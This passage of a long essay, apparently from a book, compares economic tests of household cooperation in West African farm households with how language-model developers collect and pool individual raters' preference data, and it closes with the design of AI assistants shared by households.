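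Sen allowed for that by separating a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has. A mother who knowingly gives her share of the lentils to her children is pursuing a goal of her own, and her well-being suffers. More than half of Indian women are anaemic, according to figures Almås and colleagues cite. A blood test can show whether the mother is anaemic without anyone asking her what welfare means, but it can't settle whether a health worker who brings her iron-rich food should insist that she eat it herself.

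## Separate farm plots in Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire

The studies of child benefit in Britain tested whether a couple makes choices as a single person would. They could not show whether couples wasted money, because an economist can identify waste in a couple's spending only by knowing or assuming what each partner wants.

Farming allows a test that does not depend on tastes. In much of West Africa, husbands and wives manage separate plots. Suppose a couple have two identical plots of millet, his and hers, and each plot's harvest in kilos is ten times the square root of the hours worked on it. With 64 hours on his plot and 36 on hers, they harvest 80 and 60 kilos, or 140 in total. With 50 hours on each, they would harvest about 141. Each extra hour on a plot adds less than the one before, so moving an hour from his plot to hers adds more to her harvest than it takes from his. Even if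 he wants the money for beer and she wants it for school fees, they could share the extra kilo so that both had more.

An efficient household would therefore farm identical plots the same way, regardless of its members' tastes or how much say each has. A household that farms them differently contradicts the collective model, which assumes only that joint choices are efficient. It also contradicts the unitary model, since a household with a single utility function would not waste grain either.

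### The same crop in the same year

*Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry 1995, published in 1996) ran this test on six villages in Burkina Faso. Udry noted that earlier studies of spending in Canada and Taiwan had contradicted the unitary model but not the assumption of efficiency. He used a survey of 150 households, whose fieldworkers had visited about every ten days and recorded the work, manure and harvest on each plot. His data covered 4,655 plots over three seasons, from 1981 to 1983. A typical household had ten plots and grew six main crops. Its head managed communal plots, whose harvest was supposed to feed everyone, and he and the other adults also had their own plots.

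Women's harvests were worth about $324 a hectare at the 1982 exchange rate, and men's about $246. But women's plots averaged a tenth of a hectare and men's nearly three-quarters, and small plots yielded more per hectare than large ones. Women also grew more okra and groundnuts, and hardly any cotton. Udry therefore compared plots on which members of the same household had grown the same crop in the same year, and adjusted for size, soil, slope and location. In this comparison, women's yields were lower than men's by more than 30 per cent of the average yield. The gap was 47 per cent for white sorghum and 26 per cent for a group of crops in which women specialised.

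Udry found no sign that women used worse methods, and he estimated that an hour of a woman's work was about as productive as an hour of a man's. Women's plots yielded less because they received less labour and manure. Men, children and helpers from other households all worked fewer hours per hectare on women's plots than on men's, and nearly all the manure went onto the men's. By spreading the same labour and manure better, a household could have harvested about 6 per cent more of these crops on average. This loss is much smaller than the gap in yields because the labour and manure missing from one plot raise the harvest on another, as with the two plots of millet, but it still matters to people whose income averaged less than $100 a year. In *Gender Differentials in Farm Productivity* (1995), which Udry co-wrote, Alderman, Hoddinott and colleagues put the possible gain higher, at 10 to 20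 per cent.

Udry could not rule out that the men had better soil, which an efficient household might well manure more heavily. When he left soil, slope and location out of the calculation, the gap stayed about the same, so women's land was no worse in the ways he could measure. But he described how it might have flaws he could not measure. A wife gets her land through marriage, and a suitor who knows his fields could offer the bride's family one that looks good but grows little. Walking time was easier to rule out as an explanation, because the gap persisted even on plots within a hundred metres of the house.

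### Why she keeps the plot

If a wife's land needs more labour than she can give it, she could let her husband farm it in return for part of the harvest. Udry suggests that fear of losing the land may stop her. In Burkina Faso a household keeps its right to land by using it, and one that lends a field to another household year after year may gradually lose its claim. Udry supposes that the same could happen between spouses, though he found no study of such loans within households.

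She could also try to hire her husband. Case studies from several West African countries describe husbands informally compensating their wives for farm work, often with quarrels about how much the wife had done. None describes a wife compensating her husband, whose work on her plot counts as voluntary help. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare add that if a person's influence at home depends on the income he or she actually brings in, each spouse will farm partly to increase his or her own share, even when this makes the total smaller. The notes also cite research by Goldstein and Udry in another setting, where women left land fallow less often than men because their rights to it were insecure.

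On this account, a wife who keeps an under-manured plot is choosing sensibly, because the plot will give her an income of her own next year, and that may be worth more to her than this year's extra millet. An observer looking only at the harvest might conclude that she was a poor farmer or did not care about the family's food.

### Two crops, one man

A second test, which tracks how households spend their income from crops, depends less on land quality. Duflo and Udry (2004), in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation in Côte d'Ivoire*, studied just over 800 farming households, each surveyed in two successive years in the 1980s. They sorted most of the crops into three groups: cocoa, coffee and other cash crops, which men typically grow; yams, which men also grow; and plantains, vegetables and several other foods, which women typically grow. The division is only approximate. In neighbouring Ghana,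 a woman insisted to the researcher Cheryl Doss that yams were a man's crop, then invited Doss to see her own yam farm.

The whole family gets the same rain, but its timing suits some crops better than others. Duflo and Udry used rainfall records to predict how much each group of crops would earn, then looked at how spending changed. Because everybody can see the weather and nobody can be blamed for it, an efficient couple would insure each other against it, and a good year for the wife's vegetables would affect their purchases only by making the household richer. Rain that raised income from women's crops by 10 per cent raised total spending by about 3 per cent, while rain that raised income from men's cash crops by the same proportion raised it by about 1 per cent. In an efficient household, the rain that favoured women's crops should therefore also have raised spending on tobacco, or anything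 else, about three times as much as the rain that favoured men's cash crops.

The estimates for a 10 per cent rise in income from each group were very different from this:

| | Yams | Men's cash crops | Women's crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and tobacco | −5% | +9% | +15% |
| Prestige goods, such as jewellery | −3% | +7% | +10% |
| Education | +3% | −1% | −1% |

Good yam years also made households richer overall, yet they spent less on alcohol, tobacco and jewellery. The result for education is less certain than the others because it was not statistically significant in one of the two tests Duflo and Udry used.

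The contrast between yams and cocoa is the most revealing because men typically grow both. If earning more gave a man more influence, and he used it to buy what he liked, good years for yams and cocoa should have affected household purchases in much the same way. The collective model's bargaining weights cannot easily explain why the two crops had opposite effects.

Custom can explain it. Among the Gouro of Côte d'Ivoire, whom the anthropologist Claude Meillassoux studied, yams are an "appreciated product". The household head controls them but must redistribute them to the household as food. Cash crops belong to whoever grows them, and Meillassoux saw much of the income from them spent on houses that were "monuments to the glory of their owners". Duflo and Udry suggest that other people punish a man who misuses yam money, so he has little temptation to keep it for himself.

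Economists use the term "mental accounting" for the habit of treating money differently according to where it came from, as when someone saves her salary but spends a tax refund. An Ivorian farmer's yam money differs because other people have a claim on it. His wife and children can reproach him for spending it on drink, whereas a woman who spends a refund she had meant for a holiday answers only to herself. Elsewhere, people attach prohibitions to money as well as duties. Parker Shipton described people in Kenya who regarded money from selling land, tobacco or gold as "bitter" and kept it apart from livestock and marriage payments.

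Women's income carried obligations too. In much of West Africa, a husband gives his wife a regular sum for meals, known in Ghana as "chop money", and she has to feed everyone even if it is not enough. In Côte d'Ivoire, a 10 per cent rise in income from women's crops raised spending on bought food by 4 per cent, while income from men's cash crops hardly affected it. Income from women's crops also had the largest effect on spending on tobacco and jewellery and no effect on spending on school fees, so it is hard to generalise that mothers spend on children and fathers on themselves.

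Duflo and Udry inferred these obligations by comparing their estimates with ethnographies, and did not observe anyone enforcing them. Spending on tobacco fell, although a full store of yams should free some cash for it. This counts against a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, that families with plenty of yams eat more of them. Duflo and Udry also found no evidence that local prices, changes in household size or the demand for farm labour explained their results.

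An economist could still say that the farmer prefers to spend yam money on food and cocoa money on drink. The economist could write this as a consistent ranking, as with the imaginary Hagen husband and his pig, but the ranking would have to include where each franc came from. A model fitted to the farmer's purchases in good cocoa years would predict the wrong purchases after a good yam harvest.

### The head's fields

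Custom may also explain part of the gap in Burkina Faso. Udry's data did not distinguish communal plots from those the head farmed for himself, so many of the "men's plots" may have been fields that fed the whole household. A wife or son who works on such a field can expect to eat some of the harvest, but may get nothing from working on another member's groundnut plot. When Udry compared household heads with other men, mostly their sons, the heads' yields were higher by about 18 per cent of the average, a difference that sex cannot explain. Later survey data from Burkina Faso also suggest that heads farm their plots more intensively than other members farm similar ones.

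If this is the reason, the household still harvests less than it could. Its members could all gain by moving some labour to the neglected plots and sharing the extra harvest, but they may not trust one another to share it. They don't need that trust when they work on the head's fields, because everyone knows he has a duty to feed the household. This draws labour away from the other members' plots.

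Gaps should then be smaller among close relatives, who have more reason to help one another without a rule. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) compared extended families in Burkina Faso with nuclear ones, each made up of a husband, his wife or wives, and their children. They rejected efficiency for both types, but extended families fell further short of it. In nuclear households, yields on individual plots were close to those on collective ones. Udry found no significant difference between men's and women's yields in the Sahel, the poorest of his three regions, but large differences in the other two.

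Rangel and Thomas (2019), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, raised a more serious objection. They too found that farm households in Burkina Faso failed the production test, but so did individuals when they compared the plots each person farmed alone. A person doesn't have to bargain with anyone over how to divide manure among his own plots. If he also appears to waste it, the test is probably picking up differences between plots that the survey missed, such as soil quality or the timing of rain. Rangel told the Duke Center for International Development that incomplete data were the most likely explanation for the differences between husbands and wives.

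Udry had also found that yields varied about as much among one person's plots as among plots that different members of a household farmed. He argued that a test for any kind of variation can easily miss a specific difference, such as one between men and women. He was right about that, because random errors would leave women with the better yield about as often as men. Rangel and Thomas's objection therefore explains the gap only if the unmeasured differences favour men, as they would if suitors gave away their worst fields. But it is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 6 per cent.

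Rangel and Thomas also tested whether the same kinds of household spent their money efficiently. For complex households, including those in which a man had several wives, they could not reject efficiency once their model included more than two decision-makers. This doesn't prove that the households were efficient, since a model with more decision-makers can fit more patterns of spending. But it does show that researchers should not model a man with two wives as a couple.

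The cause of the gap in yields is still disputed. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, another study of Burkina Faso, say it is unresolved whether such gaps are due to factors that surveys measure or factors they miss. Nearly all this research counts against the unitary model. Whether households allocate resources efficiently is harder to judge, but the results from Côte d'Ivoire count against it and don't depend on soil measurements.

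### Separate purses

All these tests measure how well a household cooperates, so someone must first decide who belongs to it. In Udry's survey, members of a household had to work together on at least one field and draw much of their staple food from stores under the same person's control. When someone only partly met these conditions, the fieldworkers let the household head decide. He was supposed to include anyone he considered part of the unit and under his main authority. The data that economists later used to test whether households acted as a unit therefore depended, in these cases, on the head's view of who belonged.

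In *Household budgets and women's incomes* (1980), the anthropologist Jane Guyer recalls explaining her planned research to people in two African societies. She soon learned that "a man and his wife do not share the same purse" and that there was "a men's side and a women's side". She concluded that many African kinship systems fit poorly with the assumption that a household is a single decision-maker. In a review, *Household and Community in African Studies* (1981), she pointed out that scholars of Africa had only recently begun to use the word "household" so often. They had taken it from research on peasant societies, where it implied a settled local community under a class-divided state.

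Guyer recognized that spouses could have obligations to each other. In a later passage that Duflo and Udry quote, she writes that a Yoruba wife in Nigeria could expect her husband to provide staple foods and housing. Among the Beti of southern Cameroon, wives farmed all their lives and had no guaranteed share of their husbands' cash.

Spouses may also have duties to people outside the home. In the matrilineal Akan groups of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, husband and wife belong to different lineages, and by tradition a man's property passes to his mother's kin, such as his sister's sons, rather than to his children. If an Akan man pays his nephew's school fees, a household survey may record a gift to an outsider or a purchase for himself, while his sister might see the payment as something he owed her.

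One could respond to Guyer by studying individual members instead of the household. This works well for labour and manure because each plot has an acknowledged manager, whereas a Hagen couple's pig is the product of both spouses' work. It also lets a researcher see who goes without. But a man's yams would look like his private income, which would hide others' claims on them. Felicia Ekejiuba proposed an intermediate unit, the "hearth-hold", consisting of a mother and her children. In a family with several wives, this would show differences between one wife's children and another's that a household total would conceal.

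The unit could instead include kin who live elsewhere. It would then cover the nephew's fees and the relatives who help settle quarrels over chop money. This wider unit might also help explain why Ivorian households grew after good harvests, mostly by gaining children between five and fourteen, whom Duflo and Udry presume to be foster children. But the limits of kinship are hard to define, and members of a lineage do not usually eat from one pot. As in Hagen, someone who asks what the lineage wants may hear what its senior men want.

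Udry's data give some reason to treat the household as a unit of cooperation in these villages, at least for farming, even if its members keep their money separate. By his estimate, a village could have harvested about 13 per cent more by moving labour and manure between households that grew the same crops, and about 6 per cent more by moving them between members of the same household. The larger figure may partly reflect greater differences in soil, but labour and manure evidently move more freely between relatives who eat together than between neighbours.

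The best unit of analysis therefore depends on which resource a researcher is tracking. For manure, the researcher can start with the people who farm and eat together. For cocoa money, the unit may be the man who sold the crop, and for yams, everyone he has to feed. Asking him for his household's income will produce a single figure. To learn what the money is likely to buy, the researcher would have to ask about each crop separately, and ask his wives and perhaps his sister which of the income they expect to receive.

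## Preference data used to train language models

Udry's fieldworkers knew which household farmed each plot in Burkina Faso. The engineers who train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually know much less about the people whose choices they use. The engineers ask individuals to compare answers, fit a model to the results, and often leave out who made each choice.

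### From a click to a score

Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot what to do about her mother, who has had a fall and wants to go back to her own flat. The chatbot gives two answers. One advises her to respect her mother's wish and make the flat safer, and the other to call the family together and agree on a plan. A paid rater, working alone, reads both and chooses the second.

Engineers collect many thousands of such clicks and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*). The usual formula for the probability that a rater picks answer *a* over answer *b* is

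P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

If two answers have the same score, each has a probability of one half. If the family meeting scores 1.0 and the safer flat 0.2, the formula gives the family meeting a probability of about 69 per cent. The engineers calculate a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the rater chose the family meeting, so the penalty is 0.37. It would have been 1.17 if the rater had chosen the safer flat. The engineers adjust the model to make the total penalty over all the comparisons as small as possible.

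Finally, the engineers score new answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, skips the separate reward model, but *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that it still uses datasets of preferences.

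Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. The formula doesn't distinguish between raters who are undecided and raters who disagree with each other. A gap of 0.8 could mean that each rater would pick the family meeting about seven times in ten, or that seven raters in ten would always pick it and the other three never would.

### Where the bounded person comes in

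*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the standard assumptions. When a rater chooses between two answers, her choice depends on two unobservable rewards, one for each answer, "assigned internally by the individual". This assumes that she already has a judgement, which the comparison reveals, and that she consults and defers to nobody. The set-up does not allow for a rating that two people make together, in the way that a Hagen couple can raise a pig together.

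A person's preference may not exist until someone asks for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people formed their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference influences how it forms.

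Engineers also tend to read a click as a sign of what the rater likes, although the experiments with pens found that choices match what people like more closely in some groups than in others. Some raters are not expressing a liking at all. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority to decide what a system should do. Someone who applies a company's rules on politeness is extending the designers' judgement, so her clicks are weak evidence of her own taste.

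Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters' responses are not preferences at all. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts (the questions or requests that users type). They are right that engineers should check what a response measures before averaging it. But inconsistency is not always noise. A woman who judges one answer as a mother and the next as an employee may look inconsistent, and this kind of filter could remove her from the data.

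The standard method also treats comparisons as independent draws. Suppose 1,000 raters live in 200 households of five, and the correlation between the answers of people who live together is 0.5. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so these raters provide about as much information as 333 unrelated ones. Researchers can make this correction without believing that people are self-contained, but they need a record of who lives with whom.

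Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that users often rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and like detailed, technical answers, so a reward model may fail to separate the effect of the topic from the taste of the people who ask about it. The same could happen with questions about care for the elderly. People who ask how to persuade a parent to move probably want the parent to move, and their parents do not rate the answers.

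Some developers personalise the scores, so that the same answer can score differently for different users. In practice a "user" is an account, which several people may share. Even for one person, a stored preference may fit one relationship and not another. *PairPref* (2026) tests language models on pairs of situations, one that calls for using a stored preference and one that calls for setting it aside. Someone who likes blunt advice, for instance, may want help with a gentle letter to a grieving aunt. On the main measure, a model that always or never uses the preference scores 0, and a model that separates the two situations perfectly scores 100.

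### The average rater

The standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, as if a single average rater had made all the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater was. They prove that when hidden context is present, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

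Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Engineers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

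B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. The formula implies that 58 per cent of raters would pick B over A, but only 40 per cent would. This happens because the best-fitting scores must predict each answer's total wins correctly, and B's wins in every comparison with C raise its total. With only one score per answer, the model cannot also predict the result for each pair correctly.

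The order depends on which comparisons the engineers collect. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C, A would come first. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so the answer they wanted, A, would come first.

B may be a reasonable winner. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last, and a family might sensibly settle on an option that nobody hates. But the comparisons do not measure how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. To use invented numbers, if 80 per cent of users each lose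 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent each gain 20, mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 but loses the comparison by 80 to 20.

Pooling does less harm when people disagree in similar ways about every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores can then rank answers in the same order as average utility, but that no method can guarantee this from pooled comparisons alone. When the family voted in a cycle over the grandmother's future, each option won one vote and lost another by the same margin, so the model would give all three the same score, as if the family were indifferent.

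One remedy is to fit several reward functions instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of weighted functions, chosen so that the total weight of those favouring an answer matches the share of raters who favour it. Two functions weighted 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce all the percentages in the table. Halpern and colleagues point out that the true mix of preferences cannot be recovered without raters' identities, because infinitely many mixes fit the same data.

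Both functions can come from one person who acts within two different relations, rather than from two groups of people. The imaginary woman from Auhelawa who treats six mourning feasts in ten as bwabwale would produce a 60–40 split on her own, and in pooled data her choices can look the same as those of two people who disagree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each answer, instead of one number, to detect when preference data is missing information, though their method does not identify what is missing. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. One version of their model explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A similar drop in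 data about family decisions might be a reason to ask raters whether they had answered as children, parents or strangers.

### What the datasets record about raters

Three public datasets show how much more researchers now record about each rater. *HH* is an early one from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| | HH (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
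| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Links choices to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants gave their age, religion, marital status and other details, described their values in their own words, and then talked to several of 21 language models. The researchers asked for some of the conversations to be about personal values, and suggested family and relationships among the topics. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

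Kirk and colleagues write that values are "relational and non-separable from the person, community or operating context". They take context seriously but still collect every rating from one person at a time, so a participant's husband is recorded only as the word "married". Their data also give some reason to doubt that people bring a fixed list of priorities to each choice. The qualities participants said they wanted in a chatbot were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers.

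The Community Alignment dataset covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters chose among four answers, and in 44 per cent of comparisons they explained their choice. Some prompts had ten or more raters, so researchers can see whether people disagree about the same question, which is impossible when every prompt has one rater.

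The dataset's creators also found that a language model's answers to the same prompt are often too alike for raters to show how their preferences differ. If all four answers tell the daughter to respect her mother's autonomy, a rater in Mumbai who thinks the family should decide cannot record that view. The creators tested this with an AI judge standing in for people with particular values. Training on ordinary answers barely moved a model towards those values, while training on answers written to differ from one another raised its success rate from near chance to roughly 70 to 90 per cent.

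*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from an international survey of values instead of from conversations. It used language models to turn the answers of individual respondents, 100 from each of 20 countries, into about 500,000 examples, each an invented dilemma with a preferred and a rejected reply. The survey asks about the importance of family and whether children should learn obedience, among other things, so the examples are often about family, but each one derives from a single respondent's answers.

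Agarwal and colleagues then asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of values in their country. Marriott's card-sorters in Kishan Garhi had a similar task. Answers to such questions are good evidence of a norm, but they show little about whether the person answering, or anyone who lives under the norm, is content with it.

Three other projects from 2026 record less about people's relationships. Participants in *Same Words, Different Judgments* answered a dozen questions about themselves, including their age, ethnicity, employment and time zone, but none about whom they lived with. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* includes 6,858 votes, with identifying information removed, from users who compared two websites that AI systems had built for them. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, teams of experts reviewed one another's work before accepting an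 answer. This comes nearest to a group judgement, but the experts were applying norms they had been given, not working out what they wanted as a group. None of these projects asked a couple or a family to agree on an answer.

### Written principles and machine raters

Human comparisons remain a central source of preference data in 2026. *Align AI to Our Aspirations* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many judgements come from a very small pool of raters, sometimes within the developer's own organisation, and that some developers also use synthetic data. Published research does not establish how much of any leading model's training depends on each source.

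Language models now do some of the rating. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, language models labelled pairs of answers using almost the same instructions as the human raters. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three language models agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time and with one another about 80 per cent. They also favoured whichever answer was shown second, a bias that the people in the study did not have. Replacing people with language models could therefore make ratings more uniform and introduce this bias.

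Some developers also write down how a system should behave. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a list of principles in plain English. OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec. Such documents can mention people who never rate anything. For instance, a developer could write that advice about moving an elderly parent should take the parent's wishes into account. This may help the parent but gives them no say, because the developer decides whose welfare counts and doesn't have to ask anyone.

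### Obligations that nobody chose

An Ivorian farmer's family has a claim on his yams whether or not he enjoys providing for them. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) argue in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that preference training cannot capture this sort of claim because "relational obligations are not preferences". They define a preference as something a user would choose if asked, whereas an obligation can arise without anyone choosing it. They are writing about what developers owe to people who become attached to companion chatbots, not what relatives owe one another, and they present their framework as a complement to preference training.

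Pasandi and Pasandi overstate the case when they say that training on preference data cannot represent relational ethics. Raters can prefer an answer that reminds a daughter of a promise to her brother, and the reward model will then score such answers higher. But the score measures the raters' approval. If raters grew tired of reading about duties, the score would fall even though the daughter had still made the promise. Pasandi and Pasandi are also right that a choice between two single answers cannot show what months of daily conversation do to someone.

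In 2020, before chatbots trained in this way were widely used, Sabelo Mhlambi made a broader argument drawing on ubuntu, a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other people." He argued that AI inherited a Western idea of the person as a rational individual, which colonial powers had used to deny others full personhood, and that people should judge AI systems by their effects on human relationships. If he is right, recruiting raters from more countries is not enough, because each rater still enters the data as a separate individual.

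Mhlambi's argument is a good reason to ask how a system affects the user's family as well as the user. It does not establish who may speak for the family, and Wendy James's warning about power also applies here.

In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called the prevailing approach "preferentist". Their paper, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, attributes three assumptions to it: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. They proposed that developers should instead hold each system to the norms of its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms.

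This proposal deals well with the mother who never rates an answer. A good family doctor owes something to the patient, and so doesn't simply tell her daughter what she would most like to hear. A chatbot acting as an adviser might owe the mother something similar. But people disagree about what a role requires, as older people in Los Angeles did about what a doctor should tell a dying patient. A developer would have to choose a norm, let each family choose, or find a compromise.

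Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ranking omits the reasons behind it. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. They want engineers to record "thick models of value" instead, structured descriptions that would separate lasting values from passing wants and represent shared norms and social roles. Such a model could record that someone looks after her health in order to be there for her children. They also consider plain written principles inadequate, because a phrase with no agreed meaning can easily become a slogan.

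A thick model of Miriam Willingal would have represented her duty to her father's kin separately from her fear for the other girls, which would have been better than recording only that she said yes. But someone would still have had to find out which of the two led her to agree, and then judge whether the pressure on her was excessive. Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

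### What a utility function can include

Defenders of preference models can give the economist's reply about the Hagen husband, that a utility function can include relations with other people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each person's utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features, and engineers can add whatever features they need. Suppose the features are how much an answer respects the mother's wish, spares the daughter work and includes the brother, each scored from 0 to 1. The daughter weights them 1, 1 and 2.

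| | Mother's wish | Daughter's work | Brother included | Daughter's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer flat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Family meeting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The daughter prefers the family meeting mainly because it includes her brother. So the mathematics can represent a preference about a relationship. But engineers cannot estimate the weights from a single click. They would need many of her choices between answers that differ in these respects, and a record that the choices were hers.

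Wojtowicz and colleagues then combine different people's utilities using welfare weights, much as the collective household model combines spouses' utilities using a bargaining weight. They justify the weighted sum with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, if a society's ranking of risky prospects obeys the usual rules of rational choice, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its ranking must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

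They can also limit how much any person or group may lose. Suppose one way of advising families gives the mother −5, the daughter +6 and the son +4, while another gives them 0, +2 and +2. With equal weights, the first has the higher total, 5 to 4. If nobody may lose more than 1, the second is chosen. This limit protects the mother only if someone includes her utility function in the calculation.

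Such a sum counts a clan's survival only as far as the clan's members care about it. Mhlambi might object, but the cases from Papua New Guinea are a strong argument for asking people separately. A joint report from the Kumu Kanem in 1996 would have recorded that the clan agreed to send a woman, but not that Miriam wanted to finish her courses. Strathern observed that Hagen men present their own wishes as the clan's, which suggests that such omissions would be common.

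Individual reports protect people like Miriam only if someone keeps the reports separate. Once engineers pool the clicks, an eighteen-year-old's objection to a marriage is a small fraction of a percent of the data. The standard pooled method therefore serves neither side of this argument well, because it discards information about both individuals and their relations.

### If couples were as cheap to hire

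Some practices in collecting preference data reflect engineering convenience rather than cultural assumption. Engineers hire raters one at a time because contracts, payments and attention tests are set up for individual workers, and they personalise by account because the account is what they can observe. If couples and families were as easy to recruit as single raters, engineers would probably be happy to use them for questions about where a grandmother should live. Fitting one score per answer is also a convenience, and Halpern and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues have shown how to do without it.

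The change would leave in place the assumption that a choice expresses a ranking already present inside the chooser. If a couple clicked on the family meeting, engineers would probably read the click as what the couple liked, just as economists once wrote down a single utility function for a household. The evidence suggests that this assumption about persons fits some people and some choices better than others. But it is not peculiar to one culture, since most of the students in Mumbai kept the pen they had rated highest.

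Normative individualism, the view that each person's welfare counts separately, is a moral position and not a claim about how people choose.

Researchers could test the assumption about choices fairly easily by having the grandmother, her daughter and her son each rate the two answers alone, choose one together, and then rate them alone again a week later. Suppose the grandmother first picks the safer flat, the family picks the meeting, and a week later she picks the safer flat again. Then the joint choice was probably not what she wanted, and the researchers would know that she had given way. If she picks the meeting the second time, her family may have persuaded her, or she may have learned which answer they expect. The researchers would have to ask her which it was, preferably without her children present.

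## One AI assistant shared by a household

Engineers have mostly built AI assistants for one person at a time, but a smart speaker in a kitchen responds to anyone within earshot. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, use the term "single-user assumption" for designs in which the assistant's memory, permissions and goals all belong to one primary user. They reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved, either by using the assistant themselves or by being mentioned in someone else's conversation with it.

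### Owners, managers and guests

Amazon gives each household an account owner. According to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, the owner can invite other adults, who get their own profiles and can manage the devices and shared features such as voice purchasing. Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, can't switch between accounts, so Amazon advises families either to upgrade every adult's account or to register all their devices under one, preferably the one that already has the most devices and routines. The person who likes gadgets most will therefore tend to become the owner. Adults who keep separate accounts have to share their payment methods to get the joint benefits.

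Amazon says that when voice ID is on, Alexa+ picks songs to suit the person speaking "rather than music your household has been playing collectively". Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* describes a similar feature. Recognising the speaker works well for music that one person asks for and listens to alone. It helps less when one person orders dinner for the household, because the others will eat it too.

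Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that switching a home to the new assistant changes it for everyone who lives there, and that nobody can switch it back. Household managers can decide whether guests and children may search the camera history by voice. Members with "admin" access can delete the home from the app or, Google warns, remove other people, "including you".

OpenAI tried a more equal arrangement. Its *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) invited friends, families and colleagues to plan dinners or settle a debate with "an impartial referee". Any member could leave the group or remove any other member except its creator. ChatGPT did not use its memories of individual members in these chats or form new memories from them. This protected people's privacy, but a family would have to mention the grandmother's diet again in each new group. OpenAI's *Retiring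 group chats in ChatGPT* reports that nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, although people outside the UK can still send messages in existing ones for now.

Google has given its home assistant more memory. T3's *I'm always forgetting where I put my things* gives the example of a user who asks the speaker to remember that he wants to buy his mum a hamper for her birthday. If she lives in the same house, the speaker might spoil the surprise. The assistant can also save details about people who may never have spoken to it, such as a nanny's name. It can then use those details to answer questions about what the cameras recorded, according to Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026).

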